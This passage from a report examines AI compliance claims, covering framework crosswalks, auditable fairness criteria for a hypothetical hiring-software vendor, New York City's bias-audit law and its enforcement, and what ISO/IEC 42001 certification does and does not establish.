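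| NIST's generative AI profile and AI Verify (May 2025) | The Singapore agency | None | No |
| NIST framework, ISO/IEC 42001 and EU AI Act (August 2026) | Dhiman | None for individual links | No |

The OECD crosswalk is the most relevant to Pellworth's first claim and also the least detailed. NIST marked it "Draft for Comment". Each of its seven rows lists one characteristic of trustworthy AI from the NIST framework, with matching words or short phrases from the other texts. For example, "Safe" is matched with "Safe; Safety". There is no row for human oversight, although the OECD principles discuss it. The AI Act column refers to the proposed law, not the version the EU adopted in 2024.

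Other crosswalks also rely on drafts. Microsoft used the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001, and *Crosswalk ISO/IEC 42005 Information technology* (2025), from the American standards organisation INCITS, used a draft of the international standard on AI impact assessment. Microsoft's table also contains labelling errors. Item B.2.2 is usually called "AI policy" but is "Customers" in one row, and item B.3.2 appears as both "AI roles and responsibilities" and "Management review inputs". Many of the table's links go to Annex B of the standard, which contains implementation guidance, rather than Annex A, which contains the controls.

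The number of links in a crosswalk depends heavily on how finely the mapper divides the texts. In NIST (2023)'s crosswalk with AI Verify, 13 of the 19 categories of the NIST framework have a link to Singapore's principle of human agency and oversight. *Crosswalk Between NIST AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), maps the same principle to individual actions in NIST's profile for generative AI, and only one of roughly 200 actions has a link to it. The comparison is rough because IMDA had revised its framework and the NIST text was a different one. Still, broad categories overlap with almost everything, so a user learns very little from a link between two of them. AI Verify Foundation's *Crosswalk* (2024) likewise groups five ISO/IEC 42001 controls on resources and links the group to a single heading.

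Officials have described these tables in stronger terms than their contents support. Singapore's digital ministry (MDDI) announced in *Singapore and the US to Deepen Cooperation In AI* that the joint mapping had "achieved" interoperability between the two countries' frameworks. *Explaining the Crosswalk Between Singapore’s AI Verify Testing Framework*, from the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, explains that one NIST category may correspond to several parts of AI Verify, and that the crosswalk leaves out AI Verify's technical tests because the NIST framework has no testing toolkit to match them. These include the fairness tests, which would be the most useful part for an applicant who suspects that Pellworth's software ranks women lower than men.

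More careful writers limit what they claim for a crosswalk. *Building the ethical AI framework of the future* (2026) calls its table linking the AI Act and the NIST framework illustrative, and says the table aligns the purposes of controls but does not show compliance article by article. Dhiman writes that no amount of mapping can turn an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate into conformity with the Act. A table that links a standard to a law can matter legally, as the annexes of the European standard EN 18286 may, but only because EU law gives the standard legal effect.

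It is also unclear whether other people would have drawn the same links. Keller and colleagues list inconsistency between people as one of the main problems with comparing documents by hand. Scarfone and colleagues advise mappers to have other experts review a sample, which reduces the influence of one person's bias. A stronger test would be for several people to map the same two texts separately and count how often they choose the same relation. None of the five crosswalks in the table reports such a test. NIST and the Singapore agency compared their texts in detail, but they worked together, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

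A headline figure can hide disagreement between mappers. If a second person reviewed Pellworth's 20 requirements and decided that three of the six "contained" ones only overlapped, the inherited share would fall from 30% to 15%, but the company could still advertise that it had mapped 75%.

Some recent mappings do state the relation. Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM) NIST AT 100-1* (2026) links the NIST AI framework to a large catalogue of controls and gives each link a rationale, a relation and a strength. The NIST framework's first category, GOVERN 1, is functionally a "subset of" one control, with a strength of 10, and "intersects with" another, with a strength of 8. This is much more useful to a company than two columns of item numbers. The labels are still judgements, and Keller and colleagues describe strength ratings as subjective and say that NIST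 prescribes no method for them.

### Links proposed by language models

Comparing frameworks by hand is slow, which makes automation attractive. *Your ATs to Ts* (2025), a cybersecurity paper, maps a catalogue of attack techniques to a list of security tasks, with 17,228 possible pairs. It calls such mapping subjective, so it looks for links on which opinions agree. One of its methods uses 78 existing mappings to follow chains through other frameworks. Another prompts a language model with wording based on NIST's mapping standard. A chain of overlaps can suggest a pair worth examining, but it can't show that one item contains the other.

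In *AspisAI* (2026), a language model proposes links between standards, and fixed rules then check them. The software accepts a link only if both items exist, the relation is of a permitted type, and the link is consistent with published NIST references. It flags anything else as a probable hallucination. The check should catch invented clause numbers, but it is less suited to catching a wrong relation between two real items, because Scarfone and colleagues class the references in NIST's main cybersecurity framework as plain crosswalks. Those references can show that two items are related, but not whether one contains the other.

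Kekatos and colleagues describe a further risk on the platforms they examined, where users can ask an AI assistant to suggest new links between questions. When a user accepts a link, the software copies later answers to more questions, and users can't easily tell the assistant's suggestions from links that people have drawn. If Pellworth used such a tool, somebody would still have to do the work it was supposed to save, reading both requirements before accepting a link.

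### Finding gaps and avoiding duplicate work

These weaknesses matter less when a company uses a crosswalk to plan its work than when it offers one as proof. Keller and colleagues describe how people without a crosswalk copy two long documents into a spreadsheet and search them heading by heading, while people in other organisations do the same. In one of their examples, a crosswalk links a security requirement, through a shared control, to four items in another framework. The user can then concentrate on those four instead of reading the whole document with equal care. Because the user still decides whether the items match, a wrong link only wastes some reading time.

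The comparison with 20 requirements shows that Pellworth needs to gather evidence for the six it has inherited, find the missing part of each of the nine that overlap, and start from scratch on the other five. Reusing evidence saves further effort. Dhiman gives the example of a bank that keeps one set of test results, decision logs and impact assessments for its credit-scoring system and uses them for certification, internal risk management and legal compliance. Pellworth could reuse its bias tests in the same way, provided it judged the results separately against each text. Dhiman has not yet measured how much duplicate work this saves.

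A shared catalogue of controls can help if the company starts from the catalogue controls it has implemented. The Secure Controls Framework has also mapped the international standard and the European law to its catalogue, in *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM) ISO 42001:2024* (2026) and *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM) EU AI Act* (2026). If Pellworth fully implements a catalogue control that contains both an ISO requirement and one from the Act, it has covered both. But if it starts from an ISO/IEC 42001 control it already meets and follows the links through the catalogue to an article of the Act, it could arrive at an article it doesn't meet, because each link might be only a partial overlap.

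Gaps in a crosswalk also need checking. Scarfone and colleagues advise most mappers to record only the strongest direct links, since a table with every faint connection would be useless. A missing link may mean that the mapper considered the connection too weak to include, or never looked for one. Someone who relied on NIST's table of the OECD principles could wrongly conclude that the principles don't mention human oversight. Keller and colleagues' catalogue partly addresses this problem by recording whether a mapping covers every item in the document compared with NIST's.

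A customer who receives a crosswalk from Pellworth could ask for two more columns, one giving the relation and rationale for each link and one naming the evidence behind it. The overlapping rows deserve attention first. In the row on human oversight, the evidence would be the recruiter's screen, and the customer could quickly see that it gives the recruiter no way to move an applicant up.

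## Which parts of a declared alignment can an auditor check?

An auditor who examines Pellworth's product page has to know what would make the company's claim false. The OECD's fairness principle doesn't specify this, so someone has to write an auditable requirement before the audit, one precise enough that two competent assessors with the same evidence would reach the same verdict.

### From a principle to a requirement

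Bisconti and Galisai argue in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (2026) that a legal principle becomes workable only once somebody has broken it down into tasks, documents and checks. A requirement that a system be robust, for example, needs test suites, a description of the faults to test for, and criteria for accepting the result. More generally, an auditor needs eight details. Pellworth could supply them as follows for a claim that its software is fair to men and women.

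| Element | What it settles | For "our AI is fair" |
|---|---|---|
| Object | Which system, in which use | Version 3.1 of the ranking model, for shortlisting office staff |
| Criterion | What to measure | The share of men and the share of women who reach the shortlist |
| Threshold | Which result is good enough | The lower share is at least 80% of the higher one |
| Test method | How to get the result | Count applicants and shortlisted applicants by sex, and list those of unknown sex separately |
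| Evidence | Which records to use | Every application that the software ranked from January to June 2026 |
| Assessor | Who does the checking | A firm with no financial interest in Pellworth or its customers |
| Date | When the test took place and how long the result holds | July 2026, for one year or until the model changes |
| Consequence | What follows from a failure | Pellworth withdraws the version and tells its customers within 30 days |

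An audit needs a threshold to produce a verdict rather than just a measurement. It also needs a date, so that readers can tell whether the verdict applies to the software now on sale. If failure has no consequence, Pellworth can fail the audit without changing anything.

The threshold is often the hardest detail to settle. Bisconti and Galisai argue that a general AI standard can't set one for every sector, because an error rate tolerable in content moderation would be unacceptable in medical diagnosis. They want general standards to define methods and evidence, and sector profiles to set the thresholds. For Pellworth, that would mean a recruitment profile.

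Testing also needs more care than it would for most products, because many AI systems can give different outputs for the same input. Bisconti and Galisai therefore suggest testing whether the measured property stays stable, instead of expecting identical outputs. The requirement then has to specify how much variation is acceptable.

### Fair by one measure, unfair by another

Suppose 200 men and 200 women apply for jobs with one large employer, and Pellworth's ranking puts 60 of the men and 44 of the women on the shortlist. The selection rate is 30% for men and 22% for women, so the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.22 / 0.30, or about 0.73.

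Under the four-fifths rule, a US guideline, a group's selection rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact if it is below 80% of the highest group's rate. Pellworth's software fails this test, but the rule is not the legal standard for discrimination. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) points out that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces many workplace civil rights laws, has called it "merely a rule of thumb".

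Now suppose experienced recruiters read all 400 applications without seeing the ranking, and judge 100 of the men and 72 of the women to be qualified. The software shortlisted 50 of those men and 36 of those women, half of each group. It therefore passes the equal opportunity test, which the computer scientists Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nathan Srebro proposed in 2016. The test requires qualified people in each group to have the same chance of selection.

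| | Men | Women | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants on the shortlist | 60 of 200 (30%) | 44 of 200 (22%) | 0.73 |
| Qualified applicants on the shortlist | 50 of 100 (50%) | 36 of 72 (50%) | 1.00 |
| Unqualified applicants on the shortlist | 10 of 100 (10%) | 8 of 128 (6.25%) | 0.63 |

The results differ mainly because the recruiters judged 50% of the men but only 36% of the women to be qualified. A group's overall selection rate combines the rates for its qualified and unqualified members, weighted by their shares:

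Men: 0.50 × 0.50 + 0.50 × 0.10 = 0.30

Women: 0.36 × 0.50 + 0.64 × 0.0625 = 0.22

Pellworth's claim to be fair is true if fairness means equal opportunity, but false if it means meeting the four-fifths rule. An auditor can't judge the claim until the company names a criterion.

Equal opportunity relies on the recruiters' judgement of who is qualified, though it may seem the more sensible choice for an employer who wants qualified staff. If the recruiters overlooked 20 qualified women, none of whom the software shortlisted, the correct figure for women would be 36 of 92, or 39%, and the software would fail this test too. The four-fifths rule is easier to audit because it needs no such judgement, but it ignores whether applicants can do the job. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, writes in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that US civil rights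 law applies a third criterion to any screening device, which is whether it measures what the job requires. Burrows also warns that the Trump administration is attacking the part of that law dealing with unequal outcomes, so a company that borrows its threshold from US practice can't assume that the practice will last.

Even after Pellworth has chosen the four-fifths rule, two auditors could reach different results if only one of them accounts for chance. If the software treated men and women alike, a gap at least as wide as the one between 30% and 22% would still occur about 7% of the time in a group this size. An auditor who applies the usual 5% cut-off for statistical significance would therefore report no clear difference, while one who only calculates the ratio would report a failure. The test method has to specify in advance whether to apply a significance test.

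### Tests for the EU AI Act

In *COMPL-AI Framework*, Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues (2024) tried to turn the whole AI Act into measurements for large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. They grouped the Act's legal requirements under six ethical principles from its preamble and restated them as technical properties of a model. They then chose or built benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, for those properties. They also labelled each technical requirement as applying to high-risk systems, general-purpose models or both.

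| What the Act calls for | How COMPL-AI tests it |
|---|---|
| An appropriate level of robustness | Repeats a knowledge test with misspelled, reworded or dialect questions |
| Examination of training data for bias | Measures toxic language, and the sentiment of text around words for particular groups |
| People's awareness that they are dealing with AI | Puts 74 invented scenarios to the model, which must deny being human |
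| Output that users can interpret | Compares the model's confidence in its answers with its accuracy, as a substitute |
| Information that helps explain the output | No test, for lack of adequate tools |
| Outcomes that people can easily correct or reverse | No test, for lack of a clear definition and benchmarks |
| Human oversight | No test, because the principle concerns the whole system and its use |

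Guldimann and colleagues ran the tests on 12 prominent models. Almost all scored poorly on diversity, non-discrimination and fairness, and the smaller ones generally also scored poorly on robustness and safety. Some benchmarks were themselves weak. The privacy tests, for instance, were often too simple and brittle to support a conclusion.

COMPL-AI shows that an assessor can score a model against much of the Act, but the scores don't establish whether the model complies. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of robustness, and Guldimann and colleagues note that such wording makes it hard to draw conclusions from a benchmark. If a model answers 80% of the questions correctly, and 71% when they contain spelling mistakes, an assessor still needs a pass mark to decide whether it is robust enough. Guldimann and colleagues also state that COMPL-AI is not official auditing software and that nobody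 should treat its results as legally binding. The published scores date from October 2024, and AI companies have since released several generations of models, but the suite is open source, so others can run it on newer ones.

If Pellworth's software contained a language model, the company could use COMPL-AI to test that model for bias. But COMPL-AI tests the model in isolation, so it would miss the fault in the recruiter's screen. An auditor could find that fault in a few minutes by checking the screen against Article 14.

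Passing a test also does not guarantee that the requirement behind it is met. A model could correctly deny being human in all 74 scenarios and still mislead someone in a long conversation. The same is true of tests that a company writes for itself. Pellworth could interpret the OECD's phrase "meaningful information" as a rule that any rejected applicant who asks will receive, within 14 days, the three factors that lowered their rank the most. An auditor could check this by sending 50 requests. The applicant and the company could still disagree about whether three factors are enough to be meaningful, but they would be arguing about a definite rule. It is hard to think of a comparable rule for applying the OECD's principle of inclusive growth to a single seller of ranking software.

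### New York City's bias audits

New York City law requires audits of one part of fairness. City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) bars employers from using an automated tool for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and notify applicants that it uses the tool. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has enforced the law since 5 July 2023.

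The auditor compares groups by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of these. The auditor calculates the share of each group that the tool selects or, if the tool gives scores, the share that scores above the median. The auditor then divides each group's share by the highest group's share to get its "impact ratio".

The choice of measure could help Pellworth, whose software ranks people by score. Suppose that 108 men and 92 women are in the top half of the 400 applicants. The impact ratio is then 0.46 / 0.54, or about 0.85, even though the ratio on the shortlist is 0.73. Gerchick and colleagues criticise the law's measures for this kind of mismatch with how employers use the tools.

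Local Law 144 specifies the criterion, the assessor and the date, but it sets no threshold. An employer that publishes an impact ratio of 0.5 has complied, though other discrimination laws still apply. The fines, of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, are for failing to audit, publish or notify. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, note that the city's rules let the auditor decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Two auditors could therefore follow the rules and reach different results.

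### What a missing audit means

In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) tested whether job seekers could find the audits. In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched for them on the websites and job-board profiles of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes per employer. At least two students checked each employer in the first round. The researchers then verified the students' findings and invited employers to correct errors.

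| Employers | Number | Published an audit | Published a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without open jobs there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

About 5% of the 391 employers had published an audit, but the rate of compliance is unknown because nobody outside the companies knows how many use a tool that the law covers. The rate would be 100% if only the 18 employers that published audits use one, and 6% if 300 do.

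The uncertainty comes from the definition of a covered tool. DCWP's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two employers could both buy Pellworth's software, and one could give the ranking more weight than anything else while the other tells its recruiters to weigh the ranking and the interview equally. Only the first employer would need an audit, and an applicant couldn't tell which one that was.

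Wright and colleagues list seven possible reasons for a missing audit. The employer may use no such tool, may not have heard of the law, or may have decided that its tool falls outside the definition. It may still be looking for an auditor. It may have chosen not to publish its audit, or published it where nobody can find it. Or it may have told applicants by email or post. Some of these reasons are lawful and others are not. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance", because an outsider can confirm that an employer complied but never that it didn't.

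In the earlier example of 1,000 software sellers, a missing declaration was informative because every seller had something to gain from making one. Under Local Law 144, an employer may have good reason to stay silent, because a low impact ratio could lead to EEOC action or a private lawsuit, which might cost far more than the city's fines. In interviews for a companion study, several audit firms said that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. Of the 26 employers that answered Wright and colleagues' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

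The sample came mostly from employers that hire Cornell graduates, and the students did not submit applications, so they could not see notices that employers send later in the process. But the main problem is that even a better sample would not reveal which employers use covered tools.

### What the published audits contain

Nearly all of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were above 0.8. But employers have reasons not to publish bad results, so the published ratios may look better than the full set would. Gerchick and colleagues later gathered a larger set of 116 audits, published up to November 2024, and found that 53% contained at least one ratio below 0.8. The two findings are compatible because an audit reports many ratios and counts towards the 53% if even one of them is below 0.8.

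Missing data makes even the published ratios uncertain. In 83% of the audits, some applicants' sex or race was unknown. Gerchick and colleagues estimated the possible effect by assuming that all the unknown applicants belonged to one group, and that the tool had selected either none or all of them. Suppose another 40 people applied through Pellworth's software without stating their sex. If all were women, the women's selection rate would be between 44 / 240 and 84 / 240, or 18% and 35%. With the men's rate still at 30%, the impact ratio could range from 0.61 to 1.17.

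Under this deliberately extreme assumption, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8 in the audits that disclosed how many applicants had missing data. When Gerchick and colleagues instead assumed that applicants with missing data had the same mix of groups as the others, the figure fell to 28%.

Auditors even interpreted the arithmetic differently. Under the law's definition, an impact ratio can't exceed 1, because the auditor divides each group's rate by the highest rate. Yet 54% of the audits contained a ratio above 1, generally because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, also report problems with the law's metrics, the groups it covers and the reliability of the data. They work for Eticas.ai, which built software to automate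 the audits, so they had a commercial interest in making the tests work.

### Two reviews of the same 32 companies

The New York State Comptroller examined the city's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to a law firm's account, DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and identified one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and identified at least 17 potential problems, which concerned audit quality, auditor independence, the data and how companies had posted the results.

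Two competent assessors should have agreed if the requirement met the definition of auditable. The law's loose wording may explain part of the difference, but even a precise requirement needs an assessor who knows how to apply it. DCWP had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office about possible violations. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (Mayuga, 2025), the department's head told the city council that the department lacked expertise in AI and discrimination and had received no new resources for the task.

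Mayuga also testified that the department had received few complaints. The Comptroller's staff found one likely reason when they called the city's 311 hotline to report problems with hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached DCWP. The hotline told one caller to complain to the employer, as Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. (They write for DCI Consulting, which sells these bias audits and may gain from stricter enforcement.)

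All 32 companies in the review came from researchers' lists of employers that had published an audit, so the review did not cover employers that had published none. DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to create a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about, so employers with missing audits would have remained hard to assess.

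Enforcement may become stricter. A new commissioner has since taken over, with more money and staff and an interest in algorithmic decisions. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use. The bias audit will probably stay the same for now. The consumer-protection chapter of DCWP's *Regulatory Agenda for FY 2027* (2026) lists planned rules on hidden fees, subscriptions, funeral prices and tax preparers, but none on hiring tools.

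### Do precise requirements invite box-ticking?

Critics of detailed rules worry that companies will follow the wording and neglect the purpose. Audits in New York City offer some support for this. Gerchick and colleagues found one audit that used applicant scores from a random-number function, and another whose test data gave every group the same selection rate. Neither audit shows much about how the tool treats real people. The city allows "test data" when there are too few real records, and defines it only as data that is not historical.

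Pellworth could also improve its figures without becoming fairer. If it added four women to the shortlist, the total would rise from 44 to 48 and the ratio from 0.73 to exactly 0.80. If the recruiters had judged all four to be unqualified, the equal-opportunity result would stay at 36 of 72. The software would then pass both tests without shortlisting any more qualified women. Wright and colleagues cite research on schools and scientific publishing in which measurements became less reliable once decisions depended on them, especially near a cut-off.

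These are good reasons to write requirements carefully, but not to return to a bare promise of fairness. The city's vague evidence requirements allowed the random-number audit, and a rule requiring test data from real applications would have excluded it. Gerchick and colleagues could see what had happened because the audit disclosed where its data came from, whereas a company that only promises to be fair has no method to disclose.

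Still, no drafter can foresee every way to game a test. Guldimann and colleagues note that legal texts deliberately leave judges discretion, and a judge who applies a broad ban on discrimination can object to a scheme that no test would catch. It therefore makes sense to keep the principle in force alongside the test, so that a system that passes can still be found in violation. Bisconti and Galisai also recommend families of tests over a single score, which makes it harder to pass by tuning a system to one test. If Pellworth had to publish all three rows of its results, a reader would notice that the number of unqualified women on the shortlist had risen from 8 to 12.

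## What does an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate establish?

Pellworth could strengthen part of its claim by getting certified to ISO/IEC 42001 instead of only declaring itself "aligned with" it. An outside auditor would then have examined how Pellworth manages its AI, so the employer would have more than the company's word. But that auditor may never have tested whether the software ranks men and women fairly.

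### A company measured against its own plans

ISO's *Information technology* (2023), the text of the standard, sets out its requirements in seven clauses that form a cycle. The company works out which laws, customers and other people matter to its use of AI. Its top management adopts a policy and assigns responsibilities. Staff assess the risks, decide how to treat them and carry out the plan. The company then checks the results through internal audits and management reviews, and corrects what went wrong. ISO 9001, on quality, and ISO/IEC 27001, on information security, have the same structure, so a company that already meets one of them has less work to do.

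The standard leaves most measures of success to the company. Pellworth must set its own criteria for separating acceptable from unacceptable risks. The standard also defines data quality by whether the data meet "the organization's data requirements for a specific context". Suppose Pellworth decides that women's selection rate should be at least 70% of men's. Its current ratio of 0.73 is acceptable under that criterion, although it fails the four-fifths rule. An auditor could ask how Pellworth chose 70% and whether it had considered discrimination law, since its AI policy must include a commitment to meet applicable requirements.

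The standard also requires Pellworth to carry out an impact assessment, a documented process for identifying and addressing a system's effects on individuals, groups and societies. If Pellworth had never considered rejected applicants, a competent auditor should record a nonconformity (a failure to fulfil a requirement). The impact assessment is probably the most useful part of the standard for the applicant in 140th place.

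### The statement of applicability

Annex A of the standard lists 38 controls under nine objectives, as Mohandas explains in an introduction to the annex. A control is a measure that maintains or changes a risk, such as a procedure for checking training data. A company doesn't have to adopt all 38 and can add its own. It records which controls it included or excluded, and why, in a statement of applicability.

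Two certified companies can therefore operate different sets of controls. Pellworth might exclude the supplier controls because it builds its own models, which would be reasonable if it bought nothing from suppliers. It might also exclude the control on letting outsiders report harm from an AI system, arguing that its users are employers, not applicants. That reason is much weaker, because applicants are the people most likely to notice unfair treatment. The auditor should challenge it, but a customer who sees only the certificate won't know that the question came up. SAP, a German software company, has a public web page for its statement of applicability, so a customer could reasonably ask Pellworth for its own.

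### Who checks the certifier?

Certification bodies are mostly private companies that sell audits. An accreditation body, such as UKAS in Britain or ANAB in the United States, assesses whether they are competent and impartial. ANSI's *ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015* describes the result as a "chain of trust" in which the accreditation body evaluates the certifier and the certifier audits the company.

ISO/IEC 17021-1 contains the general rules for certifiers of any management system. ISO/IEC 42006 adds rules for AI because, as ISO (2025) explains, auditors need specialised knowledge of matters such as data quality and transparency. ISO/IEC 42006 covers auditors' technical competence, their conflicts of interest and the time an audit should take. UKAS's *Artificial Intelligence Management Systems (AIMS)* lists both standards as part of its accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001. This accreditation has moved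 from a pilot programme to normal operation.

A company that mentions ISO/IEC 42001 may be in any of three positions:

| Claim | Who examined the company | Who examined the certifier | What a customer can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We follow the standard" | Possibly only its own staff | There is no certifier | Ask for the latest internal audit and the statement of applicability |
| Certified without accreditation | A certification body | No accreditation body | Ask about the auditors' qualifications and methods |
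| Accredited certification | A certification body | An accreditation body | Confirm the certificate with the certifier or in a public database |

The first group may be large. In research by BSI, a British standards body that also sells certification, 26% of organisations reported taking steps to align with ISO/IEC 42001. Those steps could range from buying the standard to completing a full internal audit.

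*Ensuring Excellence*, by the unaccredited private certifier ISO Quality Services, argues that unaccredited certification is enough for many businesses and saves them money. ISO points out that accreditation isn't compulsory and that a certifier without it may still be reputable. But the customer then has to judge the certifier's competence alone. ISO Quality Services also advertises "tailored support", which could create a conflict of interest if it included designing the system that the firm later audits. ISO/IEC 17021-1 bars certifiers from selling that kind of consultancy.

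Accreditation doesn't turn an audit into a complete inspection. Training slides by IAS (2021), a US accreditation body, cite a note in ISO/IEC 17021-1 that every audit relies on sampling and so can't guarantee full conformity. Suppose Pellworth's procedures require a bias test before each release, and its staff skipped the test for four of the last 40 releases. If the auditor picks five releases at random, the chance of missing all four is:

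(36/40) × (35/39) × (34/38) × (33/37) × (32/36) ≈ 0.57

With a sample of ten releases, the chance is still about 30%. The auditor returns for smaller surveillance audits while the certificate is valid and may notice the gap then. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, reported that its first surveillance audit in November 2025 produced no findings, meaning that the auditors found no problems in what they examined.

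### How to read a certificate's scope

A certificate covers only the activities within its scope, and the company sets the boundaries of its management system. Pellworth could obtain a certificate for "the development and support of the interview-scheduling assistant" and leave out the ranking software. If it then put "ISO/IEC 42001 certified" on the ranking software's product page, the words would be true of the company, but almost every reader would wrongly assume that the certificate covered the ranking software.

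A-LIGN's *Certificate of Registration* (2025), issued to the software company Automation Anywhere, contains the details a customer needs. Its scope covers all the AI-based automation products the company delivers to customers, including those built on other companies' language models. It lists the departments and site involved and the company's roles as AI provider and AI user. It cites the 4 June 2025 version of the statement of applicability and is valid for three years from 21 October 2025. The small print states that the certificate does not imply that any product, process or service is certified.

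Announcements often contain less information. Workday (2025), which sells software for managing staff and finances, announced on 12 June 2025 that it had "achieved ISO 42001 accreditation". The correct word is "certification", since accreditation is given to certifiers. The press release names the certifier, Schellman, but no accreditation body. AWS and the AI developer Anthropic both describe Schellman as accredited by ANAB, so Workday's certificate may well be accredited. A customer would need to confirm that. The audit also predates ISO/IEC 42006, which was published in July 2025.

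The press release gives no scope either. Workday's compliance page lists the products the certificate covers, including its human resources, payroll and talent management software. HiredScore, its AI recruiting product, is on the page's list for information security certification but not on the list for ISO/IEC 42001. An employer that wants to buy HiredScore should therefore read the certificate, which takes precedence over a web page, and ask whether one of the broader product names includes it. AWS made this easier in 2024 by naming the four services covered when it announced its certificate.

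Workday also announced that another firm, Coalfire, had independently attested its "alignment" with the NIST framework. NIST does not certify anyone, so the value of that attestation depends on the criteria Coalfire applied. In a blog post, Workday wrote that the two evaluations validate its commitment to responsible AI, "including fairness testing". However, an auditor can confirm that a company tests for fairness without judging or publishing the results.

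A company's roles can also be mistaken for levels of certification. HRTech Cube's *Eightfold AI Achieves All Three Levels of ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Certification* reports that Eightfold, which sells recruitment software, was certified as a developer, provider and consumer of AI. These are roles a company can have, and the standard has no levels.

### What the EU AI Act requires beyond the standard

Article 17 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system, so Pellworth might hope its certificate covers this duty. *EN 18286 Your Guide to the Next Major AI Quality Standard* (Naderi, Shahzad and Tirelli, 2026) compares six of the article's requirements with the two ISO standards companies are most likely to have already.

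| Article 17 demands | ISO 9001 supplies | ISO/IEC 42001 supplies |
|---|---|---|
| A strategy for complying with the Act, including conformity assessment | Nothing | Nothing |
| Design checks and tests for each AI system | General rules for developing products | Requirements for processes, and controls the company selects |
| Procedures for managing data | Nothing | Controls the company selects |
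| Monitoring of each system after its sale | Nothing | Evaluation of the organisation's performance |
| Reporting of serious incidents | Nothing | Nothing |
| Communication with authorities and notified bodies | Nothing | Nothing |

The row on monitoring shows the difference. Pellworth's management could review the year and correctly conclude that staff had finished every planned test and training course, even if the ranking software at one customer had started to place older applicants lower because the mix of applicants had changed. The Act requires Pellworth to collect and analyse data on how the software performs in use, which should reveal such a change.

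Naderi and colleagues work for BSI, which sells certification to ISO/IEC 42001 and offers services for EN 18286, the European standard written for Article 17, so BSI gains if companies conclude that they need both standards. The table by Naderi and colleagues concentrates on the gaps, but elsewhere in the slides they rate the overlap between the two standards as "high" for documentation, management responsibility, planning and support.

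ISO/IEC 42001 also has some bearing on incidents. Annex A has a control on telling users about them, and a company that follows the standard must identify the relevant requirements of interested parties, who can include regulators. Pellworth could therefore build the Act's reporting duties into its management system. But the standard lets the company decide which of those requirements the system will address, whereas the Act's reporting duties are mandatory.

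The Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), which doesn't sell certification, reached a similar conclusion two years earlier. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 JRC brief, describes ISO/IEC 42001 as "not aligned in objectives and approach" with the Act, though some of its clauses are reusable. According to the brief, international AI standards tend to protect the objectives of organisations that use AI, while the Act protects people's health, safety and fundamental rights. The standards also focus on the organisation, whereas the Act focuses on the product. The first contrast is slightly overstated for ISO/IEC 42001, which requires an impact assessment.

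The JRC brief broadly supports BSI's comparison but doesn't check it row by row. The European Commission's *General FAQ* also states that the standard's goals and definitions don't match the quality management system the Act requires, and gives this as the reason for requesting a new standard. The FAQ is authoritative on the Commission's position, but it isn't independent of the JRC brief, since the JRC is part of the Commission.

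In the BSI slides, Naderi and colleagues list EN 18286 as unpublished, which is out of date. They also wrongly write that any provider or deployer of a high-risk system will have to undergo third-party assessment, although the Act lets providers of recruitment software do the assessment themselves. The second error favours BSI, which sells assessments.

Pellworth's customers could also misread the standard's new European name as a sign that certification proves compliance with European law. The European standards body CEN approved ISO/IEC 42001 without changes on 13 March 2026, as EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026, but adoption by CEN doesn't by itself create a presumption of conformity.

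### Do certified companies behave better?

Researchers have studied this question for decades in other fields, mostly pollution. The results depend a good deal on whether anyone outside the company checks.

Responsible Care began in the US chemical industry in the late 1980s. Members of the industry's trade association promised to follow codes on pollution and safety, and at first no outside body verified that they did. Andrew King and Michael Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared the emissions of members and non-members from 1987 to 1996, weighting each chemical by its toxicity, and found that members improved more slowly. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger (2013) studied the years 1988 to 2001 and tried to correct for the possibility that dirtier companies were more likely to join. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted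 pollution by about 16% relative to comparable plants.

ISO 14001, an environmental management system standard, adds the outside audit that Responsible Care lacked. Like ISO/IEC 42001, it requires a policy, objectives and reviews but sets no limits on the outcome. Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash published two studies of it in 2005. In the first, which covered about 3,700 US facilities, joining ISO 14001 improved compliance with government regulations. In the second, which covered over 3,000 facilities, certified facilities reduced their emissions more than uncertified ones. The researchers took account of each facility's earlier record and used statistical methods to separate the effect of certification from the tendency of better-run plants to seek it. These methods depend on assumptions, so the studies are weaker evidence than an experiment.

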